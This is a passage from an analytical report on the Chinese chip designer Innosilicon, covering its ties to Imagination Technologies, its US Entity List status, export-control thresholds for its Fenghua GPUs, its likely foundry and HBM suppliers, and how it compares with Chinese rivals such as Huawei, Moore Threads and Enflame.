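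A tribunal has supported part of his account. In January 2026 it ordered the respondents, who included Imagination, to pay him $1,997,257 for unfair dismissal and other mistreatment over protected disclosures (whistleblowing), according to the Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited* (2026). The ruling makes his account of the pressure more credible, but it is weak evidence about Innosilicon, which he did not mention to the committee. He was no longer at the company by spring 2020, months before Imagination announced the Innosilicon deal, and he relied on UKCT's work for the alleged transfers.

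On this evidence, Innosilicon certainly had the right to build on Imagination's design and probably received substantial training. The claim that it received Imagination's core know-how is plausible but unproven.

### Innosilicon and the Entity List

Suppliers need a licence to provide items covered by US export rules to organisations on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the list, which also affects suppliers outside America. Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer who testified alongside Black, explained that US controls continue to apply to sensitive items abroad, while British and European controls do not apply in the same way.

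Tom's Hardware wrote in December 2024 that Innosilicon was on the US Entity List with Moore Threads and Biren, and that Imagination could no longer supply any of them. This was very probably a mistake. The UKCT finding quoted in the same article describes only Moore Threads and Biren as sanctioned in October 2023. The rule, *Entity List Additions* (2023) in the Federal Register, added 13 Chinese entities, all from the Biren and Moore Threads groups.

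Those 13 companies are listed under especially strict terms. BIS presumes that it will deny any licence application, and a "footnote 4" designation extends the ban to many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. A Taiwanese foundry that uses American machines therefore needs a US licence to make chips for Biren. Whether it needs one to make chips for an unlisted designer depends on the chip.

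Later additions to the Entity List do not appear to have changed Innosilicon's position. BIS added 140 entities in December 2024, mostly companies that make chipmaking equipment, materials or design software, according to the Federal Register's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024). The next round, in January 2025, centred on the AI chip designer Sophgo and its affiliates. Neither round included Innosilicon. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports that BIS added more Chinese firms in March, September and October 2025 and then stopped.

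Innosilicon was probably not on the list in July 2026. The 13 July version, in the eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy*, has four Chinese companies whose names begin with "Zhuhai", and none is Innosilicon. One is a Biren company in Hengqin, the district where Innosilicon announced its own base. This does not rule out a listing, because a Chinese firm can appear under the registered name of a subsidiary in another city. However, Innosilicon announced in September 2025 that it would exhibit at a TSMC forum in North America, which would be surprising for a company on the list.

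Innosilicon could still be added to the US Entity List. In December 2024 BIS listed ten companies because they might help Huawei obtain advanced chips made in China. Innosilicon named Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, as a customer in 2020, and it sells the memory interfaces that AI chips need. BIS has not said it objects to this business.

Innosilicon's ownership could also bring it under US export restrictions. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms, according to the Federal Register (2025). BIS suspended this rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, so the rule may have returned on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension. Innosilicon has not published a list of its shareholders, so a foreign supplier would have to ask for one to be sure that the rule did not apply.

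Two other American lists have different effects. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, updated in June 2026 through the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), mainly affects military contracts. The Treasury's main sanctions list freezes companies' assets and blocks most dealings with Americans. The reports on Innosilicon's links with Imagination do not place Innosilicon on either list.

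### How much computing power the rules allow

US export controls can restrict a Chinese designer's chips even if the company is not on a US trade blacklist. If Innosilicon had TSMC make a chip, the US government would claim authority over it because TSMC uses American equipment, even if no American company handled the chip. If the chip were powerful enough, TSMC would need a US licence to send it to China. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that the United States has required licences for the highest-performance chips since 2022 and by default has refused them for China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed this policy in January 2026 for some chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, but the change was meant for American products.

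BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A chip usually has different speeds for different bit lengths, and its TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length. The two-chip Fenghua No.1 has an advertised speed of 50 TOPS on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 50 × 8 = 400. Its 10 TFLOPS on 32-bit numbers would give 320. The table compares the Fenghua cards with three Nvidia AI chips, using each chip's 8-bit speed.

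| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Fenghua No.2 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Fenghua No.1, one chip | 25 | 200 |
| Fenghua No.1, two chips | 50 | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 |

Under the thresholds that BIS set in October 2023, any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 falls into the most restricted category. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this category if its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres is 5.92 or more. At a TPP of 1,600, the chip would have to be about 270 square millimetres or smaller. A second category covers some chips with a lower ratio, but it also starts at a TPP of 1,600.

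Fenghua No.1 and No.2 are therefore far below the limits. Even the two-chip card's TPP is a quarter of the lowest relevant threshold and a twelfth of the highest.

No.3 could be on either side of the thresholds, because Innosilicon has not published the chip's speed. It would reach 1,600 at 200 TOPS on 8-bit numbers and 4,800 at 600 TOPS. An AI card with 112 GB of high-bandwidth memory could plausibly exceed both, though a slower processor could also use that much memory to run large models for a few users.

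The answer would also affect customers and suppliers outside China. US rules forbid companies to deal in an item if they know that someone broke the export rules to make or ship it. BIS suspects that Chinese chips above the thresholds involve such a violation, because making them usually requires American technology. Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) reports that BIS officials apply this prohibition very broadly. They think a company could violate it by exporting a part for a server that contains such a chip, or by updating software that supports the chip. If No.3 is above the threshold, Innosilicon would struggle to sell it abroad. That gives the company a reason not to publish No.3's speed, although there is no evidence that this is why it has not done so.

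### Which factories could make the chips

A foundry relies partly on what the designer tells it to determine a chip's TPP, and the designer can lie. In 2024 a circuit that TSMC had apparently made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, so checking the customer's name against the list would not have stopped the order.

BIS responded with a rule that puts the burden of proof on the foundry, announced in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). For chips made on processes of about 16 nanometres or below, BIS now assumes that the product is a restricted AI chip unless the supplier can show otherwise. There are three ways to do so:

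- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip is below the performance threshold.
- The foundry packages the chip outside China and the other restricted countries, and checks how many transistors the finished product contains.
- An approved packaging company makes the same check.

In practice, the first option is for designers based outside China, so Innosilicon would need one of the others. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. No.1 should pass easily, because Nvidia's RTX 3060 has only about 12 billion and more than twice the advertised computing power of a single No.1 chip. Nvidia's A100, with 54 billion, would fail. A chip in the A100's class would have to come from a Chinese foundry or from one willing to break the rules.

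SMIC is the obvious Chinese foundry. Imagination expected the DXD to reach 1.7 GHz on a 5-nanometre process, but Byrne expected most of Imagination's Chinese licensees to build their chips at SMIC on a less advanced one. SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020 and cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. It can make AI chips with older machines, but at higher cost, and Innosilicon has to compete with Huawei and others for the limited output.

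Innosilicon has not said who makes any of the Fenghua chips. In 2020 it claimed to have agreements with six foundries, and it announced No.1 before the United States restricted powerful chips by TPP, so several foundries could have made that chip. No.1 and No.2 probably run at 1.25 and 1.5 GHz, which would fit a process older than 5 nanometres, but several foundries offered such a process. SMIC seems the most likely maker of No.3 if the chip is as powerful as its memory suggests. If it is slower, TSMC or Samsung could have made it.

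Design software is currently a smaller obstacle. Chip designers rely on programs from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens to lay out and check circuits. In May 2025 the US government told these suppliers to stop selling to China without a licence, but it lifted the restriction in early July. It still restricts software for designing gate-all-around transistors, which are used in the newest manufacturing processes. SMIC does not offer those processes commercially. China's best-known alternative supplier, Empyrean, was among the companies that BIS listed in December 2024. Innosilicon can still buy its software, but Empyrean has lost much of its access to American technology.

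### Where No.3's memory could come from

The high-bandwidth memory in No.3 may be harder to replace than the processor. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate world production. In December 2024, nine months before Innosilicon launched No.3, BIS began requiring licences for exports of this memory to China, including stacks that the Korean companies make with American technology.

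The restriction sets a limit of 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre. A typical HBM3 stack delivers 819 GB/s from about 120 square millimetres, or 6.8 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS said that all the HBM then in production exceeded the limit.

Innosilicon could have bought the memory stacks before the controls began, as other Chinese companies did. Seven stacks of 16 GB would give exactly 112 GB, so a single prototype would not need many. A foreign factory could also have packaged the memory with the processor. BIS judges such a combined product mainly by the processor's performance, so this would be legal only if No.3's processor met the limits. Illegal imports are another possibility, though nothing links Innosilicon to any.

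The last option is a Chinese supplier, most likely CXMT, which has been developing its own HBM. This would be best for Innosilicon, since old stock runs out and foreign packaging depends on US rules. But neither company has said that CXMT supplies the HBM for No.3.

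## Innosilicon beside China's other GPU and AI chipmakers

Innosilicon's Chinese rivals need the same factories and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and several have raised large sums on the stock market to pay for both. Their published accounts give an idea of how big a chipmaker has to be to make a difference to China's supply of AI computing.

### Graphics chips and AI chips

Most of these companies design chips mainly for AI. Huawei, the largest, sells Ascend accelerators. Cambricon, Enflame and Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin build processors specialised for AI calculations. Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Hygon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head use a more general design, closer to Nvidia's. MetaX also develops graphics chips, and Hygon makes CPUs.

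Fewer companies try to combine AI with full graphics on one chip. The best known is Moore Threads, whose products cover AI, graphics, scientific computing and video. Innosilicon claims a similar range for Fenghua No.3. Lisuan, a Shanghai start-up, entered the market in July 2025 with a 6-nanometre gaming card. 3DTested's *Blacklisted Chinese GPU makers line up to file for IPOs* describes Innosilicon as focused on gaming, but that doesn't fit No.3 well, because its 112 GB of HBM is far more than games need.

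When a chip combines graphics and AI, the graphics circuits take up space without helping to run language models, and the company has to write graphics drivers as well as AI software. But it can sell one design for game servers, engineering offices and AI data centres. This could help a small firm spread its development costs, if it can afford to support all those customers.

### Shipments of AI chips in China

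The research firm IDC counts the AI accelerators that suppliers ship to China. The table's 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) and 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), and the half-year total comes from AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026).

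| Supplier | Shipments, 2025 | Shipments, first half of 2026 | Share, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 2,200,000 | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | not given | 50,000 to 100,000 | 3% |
| Moore Threads | not given | 50,000 to 100,000 | not given |
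| All suppliers | about 4,000,000 | 2,008,000 | 100% |

Chinese suppliers had 41% of the market in 2025. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put their share above half by July 2026. Nvidia's share is the least certain number. IDC does not say whether that share includes advanced chips such as the B200, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia.

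None of these reports names Innosilicon. IDC tracks 11 Chinese suppliers, and the reports on the first half of 2026 identify only the six in the table. MetaX, Iluvatar, Enflame and Biren are probably four of the other five, because BTW Media names MetaX and Iluvatar in its account of the 2025 data, and Enflame and Biren have similar sales. That would leave at most one place for Innosilicon, which would rank below Moore Threads.

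Even a 1% share would have required Innosilicon to ship about 20,000 cards in six months. If these were No.3 cards, with 112 GB each, they would have needed 140,000 memory stacks of 16 GB. Innosilicon could hardly have collected that many unnoticed from stock that predated the US restrictions.

The IDC figures are good evidence that Innosilicon sells few AI cards, but they don't cover other parts of its business. A count of AI accelerators would probably exclude Fenghua No.1 cards used to stream games and Fenghua No.2 chips in office computers. IDC also credits each accelerator to the company that sells it, so if a Cambricon chip used an Innosilicon memory interface, it would still count as Cambricon's.

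### Revenue, buyers and software

Enflame had to compare itself with its competitors before it could list in Shanghai, and the revenue and profit figures below come from its April 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. The reply does not mention Innosilicon as a competitor. The information about large buyers comes from 钛媒体's article on Enflame's listing, and some of their orders are only planned or reported in the press, not delivered.

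| Company | 2025 revenue (billion yuan) | 2025 net profit (billion yuan) | Large buyer | US Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | AI chips not separate | AI chips not separate | DeepSeek: 160,000 chips planned | yes |
| Cambricon | 6.50 | 2.06 | ByteDance: over 200,000 chips reported | yes |
| Hygon | AI chips not separate | AI chips not separate | not named | yes |
| MetaX | 1.64 | −0.79 | not named | no known listing |
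| Moore Threads | 1.51 | not given | JD Cloud: 100,000-card cluster planned | yes |
| Biren | 1.04 | −16.49 | not named | yes |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 1.03 | −1.00 | not named | no known listing |
| Enflame | 0.99 | −1.16 | Tencent: about 80% of revenue | no known listing |
| Innosilicon | | | | no known listing |

Biren's loss is mostly an accounting effect. Before its stock-market listing, some investors had the right to sell their shares back, and the company had to record changes in the value of that right as gains or losses. 雷峰网's review of four half-year reports (2026) attributes about 1.0 billion of Biren's 1.6 billion yuan loss in the first half of 2025 to its pre-listing financing. The same cause very probably explains most of the full-year loss of 16 billion yuan, which is too large to have come from making chips at Biren's level of sales.

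The industry's results improved sharply in 2026. According to 钛媒体's *国产GPU，风浪越大鱼越贵* (2026), Cambricon earned 3.7 billion yuan in the first nine months, and Hygon 2.8 billion. MetaX earned 259 million excluding one-off items. On the same basis, Moore Threads made its first quarterly profit, 20 million yuan, between July and September. Iluvatar reported a profit for the first half, but only because shares it owned in another company rose in value by 760 million yuan.

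These companies have spent heavily. Enflame, for example, spent 3.7 billion yuan on research and development from 2023 to 2025, almost twice its revenue in that period. Stock-market investors have since supplied more money. Moore Threads sought up to 8 billion yuan and MetaX 3.9 billion, according to TMTPOST's *China's GPU Chip Startups Moore Threads and MetaX Tech File for IPOs*. Enflame sought 6 billion yuan, as 康 (2026) reported in *两家半导体企业同日IPO过会 A股助力国产芯片自主可控*, and Iluvatar sought about HK$3.7 billion, according to Caixin Global (2025). Innosilicon has not raised money on the stock market and may fund its GPUs with income from licences and custom chips.

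A large buyer can provide investment and engineering help as well as revenue. Tencent has worked with Enflame since 2019 and invested in six of its funding rounds. Tencent's engineers helped adapt Enflame's chips to real services, including the feature that turns WeChat voice messages into text. That work takes years, so a large internet company has good reason not to change suppliers. Internet companies accounted for 53% of China's spending on AI accelerator cards in 2025, according to figures in Enflame's reply, and by the end of that year only a few independent Chinese chipmakers supplied the biggest of these companies at scale.

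Telecoms operators, public bodies and other industries make up the remaining 47%. Some of them insist on domestic technology, which should suit Innosilicon, since it has aimed at xinchuang buyers since its first card. But they tend to want a complete system that works on arrival. Enflame sells them cabinets of 32 to 64 AI cards with servers, network equipment and software. Innosilicon has described running large models on eight No.3 cards, but it has not announced a system as large as Enflame's.

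Its claim of CUDA compatibility is not unusual either. In its reply, Enflame describes both Moore Threads' and MetaX's software as compatible with CUDA. Enflame chose its own system instead and says an engineer can move a moderately complex CUDA application to it in one day. If so, CUDA compatibility is useful but matters less than it once did. Liao Heng, a scientist at Huawei's chip arm, similarly argues that new compilers are lowering the barrier.

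No.3 compares better on memory, with 112 GB against 96 GB for Nvidia's H20 and 80 GB for the H100, though Iluvatar's Tiangai 300 has 144 GB. Iluvatar has also published speed comparisons, including an outside test that it says found the Tiangai 300 to be 1.05 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 in one way of running language models, as reported in 雷峰网's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？*. Iluvatar released that result itself and may have chosen a favourable case, but a buyer can at least ask to repeat the test. Innosilicon has published no comparable result for No.3.

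### How rivals coped with the Entity List

Moore Threads and Biren have been on the Entity List since October 2023, so they offer the best evidence of how a listing would affect Innosilicon. Both have kept growing. Biren's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.24 billion yuan, nearly twenty times what it was a year earlier, and Moore Threads shipped at least 50,000 AI cards in the same six months.

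Neither could legally have ordered those chips from TSMC without a US licence. Leftover stock may have helped at first, but it is unlikely to explain such growth almost three years later. The chips most likely came from Chinese foundries, chiefly SMIC. Li's *China's GPU makers go public, advance to 6nm/7nm nodes* reported in January 2026 that the industry was moving to 6- and 7-nanometre processes, and SMIC can make chips of roughly that class.

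This takes a lot of cash. Enflame said in its reply that AI chipmakers have to pay foundries a deposit to reserve future capacity. Biren's advance payments for stock and services rose from 465 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 1.53 billion six months later. Moore Threads' operations used 3.3 billion yuan of cash in the first nine months of 2026, although its loss before one-off items was only 131 million. Paying for wafers and memory long before customers pay for the cards would produce this kind of gap.

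Companies not on the Entity List are preparing for similar trouble. Enflame stockpiles important parts and is developing products with Chinese manufacturers, though it acknowledges that their yields (the share of chips that work) still need to improve. Iluvatar is also turning to alternative suppliers, according to Caixin Global (2026).

Innosilicon could probably keep designing GPUs after a listing, but it would have to compete for SMIC's capacity against companies with bigger orders and more cash. Its licensing business could suffer more. Moore Threads and Biren sell mostly in China, while Innosilicon advertises interfaces for the processes of several foreign foundries. A listing as strict as Biren's would probably end Innosilicon's trial runs at TSMC and Samsung, leaving foreign customers with much less reason to buy from it. Chinese customers that use SMIC would still need its designs.

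### Innosilicon's weight in China's AI computing

Innosilicon is almost certainly a marginal seller of AI chips. Enflame sold 66,000 cards in 2025, which gave it only 1.7% of the market.

Innosilicon could matter more as a supplier to other chip designers, because they need domestic interfaces. 钛媒体 lists licensed circuit designs (IP) among the areas where Chinese chipmakers still depend on foreign suppliers. Enflame plans to spend about 3.3 billion yuan of its listing proceeds on a four-part project, and one part is to replace foreign core IP with Chinese designs. Enflame also says that some government and state-owned customers need chips whose core IP is Chinese.

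No Chinese AI chipmaker has publicly confirmed using Innosilicon's interfaces in a current accelerator, so it is unclear whether Innosilicon is meeting the demand for domestic IP. Enflame does not say whether it will buy this IP or develop its own. Huawei has the engineers to design its own interfaces, whatever it licensed from Innosilicon in the past. The most likely customers are smaller designers that cannot afford a separate team for each new memory standard.

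A more generous view is that Innosilicon does not need to be large, because a profitable licensing business and many small chipmakers can together make China self-sufficient. Some market evidence supports this. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026. Biren's managers say AI computing is so scarce that Chinese cloud companies are keen to test new domestic GPUs, and Tencent planned to add more Chinese chips in the second half of the year. Morgan Stanley expects China to meet 45% of its own demand for AI chips in 2026, 68% in 2027 and 95% in 2030.

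But small companies supply a modest part of this growth. Huawei and T-Head together shipped more accelerators in the first half of 2026 than all other suppliers except Nvidia combined. Shipment counts also don't measure what the cards can do. In its reply, Enflame acknowledges that foreign chips still dominate the initial training of models with a trillion or more parameters. Huawei is again closest to changing this, since 钛媒体 reports that DeepSeek will train its V5 model on Ascend chips from the start.

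The larger problem with this view is that Chinese designers share the same bottlenecks. Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 depends on growth in advanced manufacturing capacity and in the supply of Chinese HBM. While both are scarce, each wafer SMIC processes for Innosilicon leaves one fewer for Huawei or Moore Threads, so another GPU brand gives buyers more choice but adds little to total supply. The claim that Innosilicon's licensing business is profitable is also an assumption, because the company has never published its earnings.

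Innosilicon's memory interfaces could add more to China's AI computing than its own graphics cards do, if other chipmakers adopt them. If a good interface let designers use Chinese LPDDR6 in place of HBM, they could build more accelerators, though slower ones.
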